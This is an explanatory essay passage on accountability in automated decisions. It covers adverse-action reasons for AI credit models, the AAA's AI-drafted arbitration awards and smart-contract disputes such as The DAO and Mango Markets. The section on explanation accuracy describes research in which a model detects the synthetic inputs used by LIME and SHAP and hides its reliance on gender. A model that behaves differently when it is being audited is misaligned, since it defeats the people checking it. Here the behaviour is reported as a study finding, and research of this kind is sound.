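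Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that records of decisions become less adequate as systems become more complex. A fixed set of rules can leave complete evidence of a decision, an ordinary machine-learning model leaves much less, and a chain of agents may scatter both evidence and responsibility among the agents. This is one researcher's analysis and was not tested on real banks. Regulators seem to share the concern. In October, Reuters reported that the three federal agencies were asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). State supervisors had issued their own framework for examiners in September. It covers explainability but creates no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence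 Supervisory Framework*.

In April the three federal agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request about how the agency examines banks' technology.

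### Why a lender must give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected borrower to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, even though she can't read the bank's model inventory. The lender must send her an adverse action notice that either gives those reasons or tells her she can ask for them. The lender can't say only that she missed the required score or didn't meet the bank's internal standards.

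The notice helps applicants correct errors in the data. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of "a missed payment in March" and she paid on time, she can produce a receipt. The notice also makes discrimination harder to hide, which is the main reason Congress passed the law.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the act against many lenders, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its algorithm was too complicated to explain, or pick the nearest item on a standard checklist if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), an anonymous compliance guide, treats the 2023 circular as still applicable. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular. The OCC's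 November framework names adverse action notices as an obligation that AI does not change, and SR 26-2 does not change it either.

### Dividing the blame between two factors

A lender that uses a complex model has to calculate the principal factors in its decision. Many lenders use a method based on a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley about how members of a group should share what they earn together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the method to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

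Suppose factor A alone would lower an applicant's score by 30 and factor B alone by 10, but together they lower it by 60. The extra 20 comes from the combination, as when high debts are riskier for someone with an unstable income. Shapley's method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

| Order | Due to A | Due to B |
|---|---|---|
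| A first, then B | 30 | 30 |
| B first, then A | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

The results always add up to the full 60, and the method splits the shared 20 equally. This is a fair way to divide blame, but it does not show the applicant what would happen if she fixed one problem. If she removed A, only B's 10 would remain, so her score would rise by 50, not 40. If she was 45 points short of approval, she could wrongly conclude from the figure of 40 that fixing A was not enough.

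With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations to try, so programs often estimate the answer. A more basic difficulty is that the program has to compare the applicant with somebody. A simple model might deduct one point for each $1,000 of income below a reference level, and one for each percentage point of debt payments above a reference level.

| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
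|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Debt payments, share of income | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| Points lost for income | | 10 | 30 |
| Points lost for debt | | 20 | 25 |

Her main problem is debt when she is compared with all applicants, but income when she is compared with those who narrowly passed. Both columns use the same model, and both answers are correct. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts either comparison, so two honest lenders with the same model could give her different principal reasons.

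### Are the explanations accurate?

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research group FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, tested several companies' tools for explaining lending models built from credit-bureau data. One test changed the factors a tool had named and measured how far the model's prediction moved. Some tools reliably found factors that mattered, in both simple and complex models, but the tools differed and none was best at every task. A lender could therefore meet its duty with the right tool, but a bank that bought one without testing it could easily send out false reasons.

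Different methods can give different explanations for the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six of them in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using data that included German loans, and found that they often ranked the factors differently. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements in their own work and had no principled way to resolve them. Yujia Chen, Raffaella Calabrese and Belen Martin-Barragan found in 2024 that explanations of credit models became less stable as defaults became rarer in the data. This is a problem for well-run lenders, which have few defaults.

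The most worrying results show that explanations can be deliberately manipulated. SHAP and a similar method called LIME alter an applicant's details and observe how the model responds, so they test it on people who don't exist. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a model that could usually detect these artificial applicants, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test. It judged real applicants by gender and artificial ones by a harmless factor. On the German loan data, the explanations often attributed its decisions to the harmless factor. The trick worked less well on SHAP than on LIME.

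An examiner who could test the model on real applications, changing only the applicant's gender, would probably catch this particular trick. The borrower could not, because she sees only one decision and the reasons the lender chose to send.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Other countries have kept firmer expectations of their banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published five principles on model risk that took effect in May 2024. They cover keeping an inventory of models, governance, development, independent validation and what to do about a model's weaknesses. The principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, and each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management. The principles do not exclude generative AI, and under them a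 model that is hard to explain counts as riskier.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final guideline on model risk in September 2025, effective May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI. Like the old American guidance, it expects a model inventory and independent review, with stricter treatment for riskier models. Canada and the United States have moved in opposite directions within about a year.

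The European Union has gone further, with legislation. Its AI Act classes systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers will have to document them, build in automatic logging and design them so that a person can oversee them. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed them until 2 December 2027.

European borrowers can already demand an explanation under data protection law. In a case decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which a Shapley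 figure does not show. If the company claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

The European approach is strong as written, but its most detailed requirements do not apply yet. The American duty to give refused borrowers reasons is older, and it is easier to use because the lender has to act without waiting for a lawsuit. The American rules are now the weakest of the four on the bank's own understanding of its models.

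### Require understandable models, or test the results?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and courts should not use opaque models for serious decisions when an understandable one would do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it completely, since if it did, nobody would need the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong some of the time, and the borrower can't tell when. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team built an understandable model of home-equity loans that was about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried. That is only one dataset, but most consumer lenders use the same kind of data, ordinary tables of payment histories and debts.

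People who can follow a model may still miss its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at spotting its large errors, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, so trained validators might do better, but JPMorgan's reviewers had far more expertise and also missed a simple arithmetic error.

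The philosopher Alex John London defends the opposite position with examples from medicine. Doctors could see that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. On this view, a bank should show that its model predicts defaults accurately and treats groups fairly, but it need not explain why the model works. Blattner, Spiess and Scott Nelson give a more precise version of this argument in *Unpacking the Black Box*. In their theoretical model, a regulator who allows only simple models usually gives up too much accuracy, as long as the lender's aims are not too far from the public's. They also find that a general explanation of the average decision is a poor audit tool, and that the regulator does better with tests that target the particular way the lender might misbehave, such as by creating racial disparities.

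Aspirin is a helpful comparison partly because it differs from a lending model. Researchers can give a drug to some patients and a placebo to others, and the drug does not change when doctors start to rely on it. A lender, however, sees repayments only from the people it accepts. If its model wrongly rejects everyone who has recently changed jobs, those people never get the chance to repay, so the mistake never appears in the data. The lender misses out on profit, but its accounts show no loss that would prompt it to correct the model.

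Rudin's position therefore seems stronger for ordinary consumer loans, where understandable models appear to be nearly as accurate as other models and their explanations are true. Her rule would be much harder to apply to a language model that reads contracts or investigates fraud, because nobody has an understandable model that does the same work. Testing the language model's results is the only practical choice, and it works better for frequent decisions with quick outcomes than for a 20-year loan or a financial crisis.

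A lender can also pay to test its refusals. Suppose it approves 1,000 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would have rejected and lends each $5,000. If 10 percent default and repay nothing, the lender loses $500,000 before counting interest from the rest, but it learns how many of those people the model had misjudged. A wrongly refused applicant who received a specific and truthful notice might have exposed the same mistake for only the cost of a letter.

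## Arbitration and the AI arbitrator: disputes settled without published decisions

Unlike a lender, whose refusal letter gives reasons to one borrower, a public court publishes its reasons when it decides an important case, and people outside the dispute can rely on them. In 1995, for instance, New York's highest court ruled on a contract clause that let a building contractor hold back a subcontractor's money until the project's owner had paid. The court held that such a clause was void if it made the subcontractor bear the risk that the owner would never pay. Any subcontractor in New York could then look up the ruling before signing a contract, and so could its bank before lending to it.

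In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of a private decision-maker. Arbitration seldom produces precedents, which are published decisions that guide later cases. An arbitrator could have ordered the contractor to pay the same amount, but the award would normally have stayed private and might have given no reasons.

### Who pays for a precedent

In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that a judge both settles a dispute and states a rule for future cases. A private judge can charge the parties for settling their dispute, but the rule mostly benefits outsiders, who can use it without paying, so private judges will supply too few rules.

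Suppose two firms disagree about an unclear clause that 200 other pairs of firms also use. A carefully reasoned, published decision costs $20,000 more than a bare verdict and saves each of the other pairs $1,000 in legal fees, or $200,000 in total. If the two firms expect to meet the clause only once more, the reasoning saves them only $1,000, so they won't pay the extra $20,000. Landes and Posner added that a private judge may prefer to leave the rule unclear, because clear rules lead to fewer disputes to judge. Public courts avoid the problem because taxpayers pay for them.

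Some private tribunals do publish their reasons. The National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body, publishes its arbitrators' decisions, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein has studied in detail. Trademark owners who want to take a domain name from someone else usually bring the case to a private panel, and the rules require the panel's full decision to be published online, with rare exceptions. Tens of thousands of these decisions now exist, and panels regularly follow them, though they are not bound to.

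In *Arbitral Precedent* (2007), Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler compared how often different kinds of tribunal cite earlier awards. Sports arbitrators and those who hear investors' claims against governments cited them often. In ordinary international commercial arbitration, where awards are mostly confidential, only about 15 percent of the 190 awards she examined cited another award.

Landes and Posner therefore seem right about a judge who sells decisions one at a time, but an organization can solve the problem if it gains from clear rules and can spread the cost. Grain traders deal with one another under the same trade rules for years, so their association has a reason to explain those rules. But a trade body may still choose secrecy. Bernstein found that New York's diamond dealers kept their arbitrators' reasoning private but publicized the names of members who failed to pay. The medieval judge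 in the 1990 model similarly kept a record showing only who had an unpaid judgment.

### Disputes that never reach a court

Many Americans agree to arbitration before they have a dispute, because a clause in a job offer or a phone contract requires it. In a 2018 report for the Economic Policy Institute, Alexander Colvin estimated from a survey of employers that such clauses covered 56 percent of nonunion private-sector workers, about 60 million people. Imre Szalai (2019) counted at least 826 million consumer agreements with arbitration clauses in force in 2018, more than two for every American.

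Very few of these people file a claim. Colvin estimated about one claim a year for every 10,400 covered workers, which would be fewer than 6,000 nationwide. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2015) found that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the main provider, received about 616 consumer cases a year from six markets combined, including credit cards and payday loans.

In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), Cynthia Estlund compared how often workers bound by arbitration clauses file for arbitration with how often other workers go to court. She concluded that more than 98 percent of the expected claims were missing. Some of the missing claims were probably weak or settled informally, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers had been wronged. Many good claims are also too small to be worth bringing alone. In 2011 the Supreme Court let a phone company use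 its arbitration clause to block a class action, in which many customers sue together, over a charge of about $30 each.

Online marketplaces settle far more disputes than arbitrators do. According to its designers, eBay's system has handled about 60 million a year, around 90 percent of them without staff involvement. A buyer picks a complaint from a menu, such as an item that never arrived, and the software suggests solutions and gives the seller a deadline. If the buyer and seller can't agree, eBay decides and can enforce a refund through the payment system. This serves someone who has lost $30 much better than a court would. But eBay doesn't publish a body of reasoned decisions, so a seller who loses ten similar disputes has to guess what will decide the eleventh.

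Outsiders can see a little more of consumer arbitration, because California requires providers to publish a list of their consumer cases with the company's name, the result and the amount awarded. The list can show that a bank won most of its cases, but it doesn't give the arbitrators' reasons.

### Shareholders' claims

Shareholders could usually still go to court, partly because the SEC had long discouraged companies from selling shares to the public with a mandatory arbitration clause. On 17 September 2025, the SEC announced in a policy statement that such a clause would no longer affect whether it accelerates a company's registration, usually the last step before the shares go on sale. It reasoned that the securities laws do not override the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. Caroline Crenshaw, the commissioner who voted against the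 statement, objected, among other things, that arbitration takes place in private.

State law limited the immediate effect. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where an amendment that took effect that August appears to rule out these clauses by requiring companies to let shareholders sue in at least one court in the state. Zion Oil & Gas, a small exploration company based in Dallas, adopted an arbitration bylaw within a few months.

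If many companies followed, the disclosure rules could become less clear. Much of what American companies know about those rules comes from shareholders' lawsuits. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), investors sued a company that had denied being in merger talks, and the Supreme Court explained how to judge whether such talks would matter to investors. Companies still use that test when they decide what to disclose. An arbitrator could have compensated the same investors without giving other companies any guidance.

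### A case before the AI arbitrator

On the day of the SEC's statement, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) announced that software would soon draft some of its awards. It built the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and on expert-labeled examples, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. On its home page, the AAA now also lists its commercial cases of the same kind as eligible.

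Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the case would go as follows.

1. The subcontractor files a short claim online and pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The contractor has 10 business days to respond and to agree to the process. If it refuses and the contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator.
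3. The subcontractor sends in its arguments and evidence, the contractor answers, and the subcontractor replies. Each has 10 business days. The AI summarizes the material, and the parties can correct the summaries.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. She must disclose any connection with the parties, and either of them can object to her.
5. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both parties comment on it.
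6. The AI analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives the AI feedback.
7. The AI drafts an award with "brief reasoning". The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it before she signs. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties can therefore check whether the AI has understood what they sent, but not how it reached a result, because they never see the analysis in step 6 or the draft in step 7. The American Arbitration Association confirms this in the questions and answers on its *AI Arbitrator* page. If the human arbitrator changed the draft, the parties won't know what she changed.

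After the award, a party has 10 business days to ask the arbitrator to correct a typing or calculation error, but she cannot reconsider the decision. The AAA keeps the case confidential. A court can enforce the award. Courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased or exceeded her powers, but they generally cannot examine her reasoning, the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

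Much therefore depends on the arbitrator's review. The AAA says that the AI decides nothing and that a human always determines the outcome, yet under its own rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and thinks arbitrators could end up only checking what the AI has written. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must look. The fee probably limits the review too, since even if the whole $2,500 went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour, it would pay for a little over six hours.

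Outsiders can't easily tell whether an arbitrator has relied too much on AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would detect overreliance in an award without obvious mistakes such as invented citations. California's senate passed a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

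### Projections without awards

In an early estimate reported by the law firm Gowling WLG, the AAA put the system's savings at 20 to 35 percent in time and 30 to 50 percent in cost. The AAA now claims savings of 20 to 25 percent in time and at least 35 percent in cost, and calls these "early results".

These figures do not appear to come from decided cases. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), published in February, attributes them to tests of the system. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA does not appear to have published a count of awards since then, or any comparison of AI-drafted awards with awards arbitrators wrote unaided.

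The projections are also hard to reconcile with one another. Akin Gump reports that the AAA expects cases to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Going from 60 days to 30, or from 75 to 45, would save 40 to 50 percent, about twice what the AAA claims elsewhere. If the parties use all the time the rules allow, the case above takes 45 business days, or about 63 calendar days, not counting time for comments on the summary. AI can shorten the arbitrator's work, but a case will finish in 30 days only if the parties file early.

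### Language models compared with judges

Experiments give some idea of how a model behaves as a judge. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic.

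The human judges were swayed by sympathy but hardly by precedent. GPT-4o, like the law students in the same experiment, followed precedent and was hardly swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran changed its instructions but could not get it to decide as the judges had. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a second experiment, about which state's or country's law applied to a dispute. Human judges disagreed and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error.

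A firm that wants to know its legal position might well prefer the model. But both cases were simulations with clear rules, and a construction dispute often depends on whether a site diary is credible or a delay was reasonable. Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what led to its decision. Judges' opinions can hide their real reasons too, as his results on sympathy suggest, but a higher court can reject a judge's published reasons, whatever her motives were.

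Models have done much worse at writing decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several of them on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72 percent on factual correctness but less than 40 percent on legal reasoning. One examiner remarked that a model's text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

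Less careful readers might not notice such mistakes. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated chatbot-drafted judgments above human ones on several measures. They rated even the judgment by Llama 2, a weak model by then, as more comprehensive and accurate than the human one. Most likely, they mistook fluency and thorough structure for accuracy. Newer models would probably do better on the Polish exam, but their mistakes may also be harder to spot, especially for an arbitrator who has only six hours.

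### Cheaper arbitration and the number of disputes

The case for automation is strongest for people who now get no decision at all. Suppose a subcontractor is owed $20,000 and has a 60 percent chance of winning, so its claim is worth $12,000 on average. If arbitration costs it $15,000 in fees and lawyers, it will give up. If AI cuts that cost by 40 percent, to $9,000, the claim becomes worth bringing, and a contractor who knows this may pay without a fight. Because the debt is real, paying it corrects a mistake that the market would otherwise have missed.

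The same saving also makes weak claims worth bringing. A $50,000 claim with a 20 percent chance of success has an expected value of $10,000, so it becomes profitable at the lower cost. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* tells arbitrators that the system increases the "speed and volume" of cases and could bring them more work.

Arbitration clauses had kept claims down mainly because each one was too much trouble to bring. Once claims became easier to prepare, law firms recruited thousands of customers online and filed a separate claim for each, and the company had to pay most of the fees. Amazon faced more than 75,000 such claims and dropped its arbitration clause for customers in 2021.

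Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) further object in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that cheaper legal work may not reduce the cost of a dispute, even if the number of disputes stays the same. The outcome often depends on which side's lawyers do better. Suppose each side spends $10,000 on 100 pages of argument. If AI cuts the cost of a page from $100 to $10, either side could save $9,000 by still filing 100 pages, but it would risk losing to an opponent who still spent $10,000 and filed 1,000. Both may then keep spending $10,000. Their chances don't change, and the arbitrator receives 2,000 pages instead of 200.

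Curl and colleagues use the historical example of discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search should have made discovery cheaper, but companies also had far more documents to search, and lawyers could burden the other side by requesting or handing over too many. Among Fortune 200 companies, the average yearly cost of large lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitization caused the increase.

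The AI arbitrator avoids part of this problem because it has no such document exchange and allows only a few rounds of argument. But its rules don't limit the length of a submission. A human arbitrator paid a small fixed fee to review 2,000 pages would have to rely heavily on the AI's summary, so longer submissions could reduce human review.

### Where new reasoning would come from

A system trained on past awards depends on earlier human reasoning. In 1976 Landes and Posner described precedents as a stock of capital that wears out as laws and business practices change. Public courts partly replenish this stock, because doubt about a rule leads to lawsuits, which produce new decisions. If the disputes go to confidential arbitration instead, they don't produce published decisions.

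Suppose that 60 of the 1,500 training awards concern late payment, and that arbitrators sided with the subcontractor in 48 of them. The model will probably learn to favor subcontractors in such cases. That tendency works as a rule, but no document states it, so a contractor's lawyer cannot look it up, argue that it conflicts with the 1995 decision or show that her client's case is different. Even the AAA would have to run tests to find it. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er warns that training on past awards could entrench old biases and suppress arguments that the awards do not contain.

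Human review adds new reasoning, but retraining could outweigh it with the model's own mistakes. Suppose builders start using a new kind of clause and the model misreads it in 20 cases. Arbitrators catch the mistake in 5 and approve the other 15. If the AAA later trains the model on those 20 awards, the wrong reading will outnumber the right one three to one, and all 20 will carry an arbitrator's signature. The losing parties are the most likely to object, but they don't see the model's drafts or one another's awards.

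The AAA also offers something that resembles a precedent. Its Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, uses the same technology to predict how an arbitrator might decide a case before anyone files it. A subcontractor could use the prediction to judge its chances, as it might use a published ruling. Landes and Posner identified a problem with precedents, which is that outsiders use them for free. The simulator avoids this because the AAA can charge for each prediction. But the subcontractor gets a prediction only for its own facts, based on one side's account, and the prediction may change when the AAA updates the model. The subcontractor could also reword its claim until the prediction improved, but the improvement would reflect how the model responds to wording more than what the contract requires.

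Arbitrators who decide some cases without seeing the AI's draft would be a better source of new reasoning. If this added $8,000 to the cost of one case in 20, it would add $400 a case on average. Comparing those awards with the AI's drafts would show how often the two disagree, and comparing them with awards based on reviewed drafts would give some idea of how often arbitrators approve drafts they would not have written. The AAA has a reason to pay for this because its product depends on fresh human reasoning, but it has much less reason to publish the awards, since a competitor could train its own model on them.

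## The DAO and later crypto cases: markets whose only law was code

Arbitration replaces a public court with a private judge, but some programmers would rather have no judge. They write agreements as smart contracts, which are programs that hold money or other digital assets and move them automatically when the conditions in their code are met. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which takes a coin and releases a drink without the buyer and seller having to trust each other.

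Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies so that no single owner can quietly change it. Suppose someone deposits digital tokens worth $150 with a smart contract and borrows $100. If the tokens fall to $120, the program sells them and repays the lender. The lender doesn't need to know who the borrower is and has no reason to sue, because the program already holds the collateral. Supporters conclude that such a market doesn't need courts. It also looks unusually legible, since anyone can read the exact rules before agreeing to them.

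### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund with no managers. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether. In May 2016, investors used ether to buy tokens that would let them vote on which projects to fund. More than 11,000 people put in over $150 million, according to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*. They agreed that the terms were "set forth in the smart contract code" and that the code overrode any plain-English explanation on the fund's website, even for investors who had read only the explanation.

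Investors who disliked the fund's choices could leave with their share. But the program paid departing investors before it updated its record of what they were owed. On 17 June someone used a second program to request the same payment repeatedly before the update happened. The SEC later reported that the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into an offshoot that the attacker controlled. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that they had only used a feature of the code that everyone had accepted.

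The code had been public for weeks, and a security firm had reviewed it. Eight days before the attack, the programmer Peter Vessenes published a warning about this type of flaw in Ethereum contracts. The company that had written most of The DAO's code then assured investors that their money was safe. Reading the code was not enough, because the loss came from how another program could interact with it, and investors had no copy of that program. A week after the attack, the Ethereum developer Szilágyi (2016) admitted in *DAO Wars* that smart contracts took "much more effort" to write than he and his colleagues had expected.

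### How Ethereum reversed the withdrawal

The DAO's own rules froze the ether in the offshoot for 27 days, which gave the investors time to act. Volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to "steal the money back", as Fortune (2016) put it, and partly succeeded. Developers also proposed that miners, who ran the computers that added transactions to the ledger, refuse any transaction that moved the fund's ether. The developers had missed a serious flaw in this short emergency repair, which would have let anyone clog the network cheaply. Researchers found the flaw days before the repair was to start, and the developers dropped it.

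That left a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the ledger in two unless everyone adopts it. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision, and turned to the community. An online poll gave people one vote for each ether they held. OpenSea puts the result at 3.96 million votes for the fork and 0.57 million against, which matches the 87 percent in favor reported in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. Holders voted with less than 6 percent of the roughly 82 million ether that existed.

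The fork took place on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the rescuers had secured, into a contract that paid investors back. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin reported that roughly 85 percent of miners had joined the new ledger and that investors had already received 4.5 million ether. The ether taken in the attack was worth roughly $40 million by then, according to *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on AVC, an investor's blog.

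A minority kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic and called the blockchain "absolute truth" in their declaration of independence. The attacker still had 3.6 million ether on that ledger. The foundation said it would put its resources into the new ledger, and Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both.

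The two ledgers now listed different owners for the same ether, and each was correct under its own rules. People could tolerate this because the coins existed only on the ledgers. If the tokens had stood for houses, or for dollars in a bank as stablecoins do, someone outside the ledgers would have had to decide which one counted.

The fork worked like an appeal, but it left no reasoned decision for later victims to cite. In November 2017 a user accidentally froze about 514,000 of other people's ether, then worth more than $150 million. The owners also asked for a rule change, but lost a similar poll in 2018. The community was less willing by then, and they had no precedent to point to. Such rescues still happen on some blockchains. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* links to a report that Gnosis Chain forked to recover $9 million from a later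 theft.

The DAO was also subject to laws outside its code. Although the SEC brought no charges, it concluded in 2017 that The DAO's tokens were securities, so the disclosure laws of the 1930s had applied to their sale from the start.

### Mango Markets and the word "borrow"

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, a trader in Puerto Rico, took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform built from smart contracts. He opened two accounts there and had one sell the other a very large bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO on several exchanges, and its price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour.

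With round numbers, suppose account A buys a bet on 400 million tokens from account B at 4 cents each. If the price rises to 34 cents, A gains $120 million on paper and B loses the same amount. B holds only $5 million, so it can't pay, but the program counts A's gain as collateral and lets A withdraw other users' deposits against it. When the price falls back, A's collateral disappears and those users bear the loss.

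Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. He returned about $67 million after Mango's token holders voted to let him keep the rest as a "white hat" bounty, a reward for finding a flaw (Cointelegraph, *CFTC files suit against Avraham Eisenberg for market manipulation in Mango exploit*). The token holders promised not to pursue criminal charges, but they could not bind the government, which arrested him that December. As his trial opened, Axios' *Crypto trader disputes talk of manipulation in Mango Markets case* (2024) predicted that the defense would argue that anything a market's software allows is permitted, a view known as "code is law". The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

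On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) points out that courts rarely do this. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not tied the trading closely enough to New York, where they had brought the case. That ruling did not address whether the trading was lawful. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the government had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement.

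Prosecutors had argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg implied that he would repay. The judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and that the button could just as well have read "access collateral". The program itself had also measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg had not misstated it. DL News reports that in their appeal, filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors replied that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid.

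I think the prosecutors' best argument rests on the guide. If the guide was part of the agreement, nobody could learn the full terms from the code alone. Otherwise, a user who relied on it had no more protection than The DAO's investors.

The ruling is also narrower than "code is law" in its scope. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court did not extend its reasoning about Mango's permissive design to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges, which it judged by their effect on the wider market. Juries find these cases hard too. In November 2025 a New York jury could not agree on whether two brothers had committed fraud when they took about $25 million from automated traders by exploiting software that orders Ethereum transactions.

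Organizations could at least say in advance how far their code governs. LexDAO (2022), a group of lawyers and programmers, suggested to Wyoming legislators that blockchain organizations do this by ticking a box. The options would range from code running nearly everything, with people intervening only in emergencies, to an ordinary written agreement taking precedence, with code handling jobs such as voting. This would have settled much of the argument over the word "borrow", though members of an organization cannot exempt one another from the criminal law.

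### When token holders vote on a fact

A smart contract can read its own ledger but relies on an outside service, called an oracle, for information about events elsewhere. Mango's oracle correctly reported the price at which MNGO was trading, but Eisenberg had just created that price.

Polymarket, where people bet on events, uses an oracle called UMA to settle facts that can't be looked up as prices. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If others dispute the answer persistently enough, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side lose a little of their stake.

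By March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The vote to settle the market came out as "yes", although the two countries didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Traders found that one large token holder had apparently cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but refused refunds, saying the system had worked as designed.

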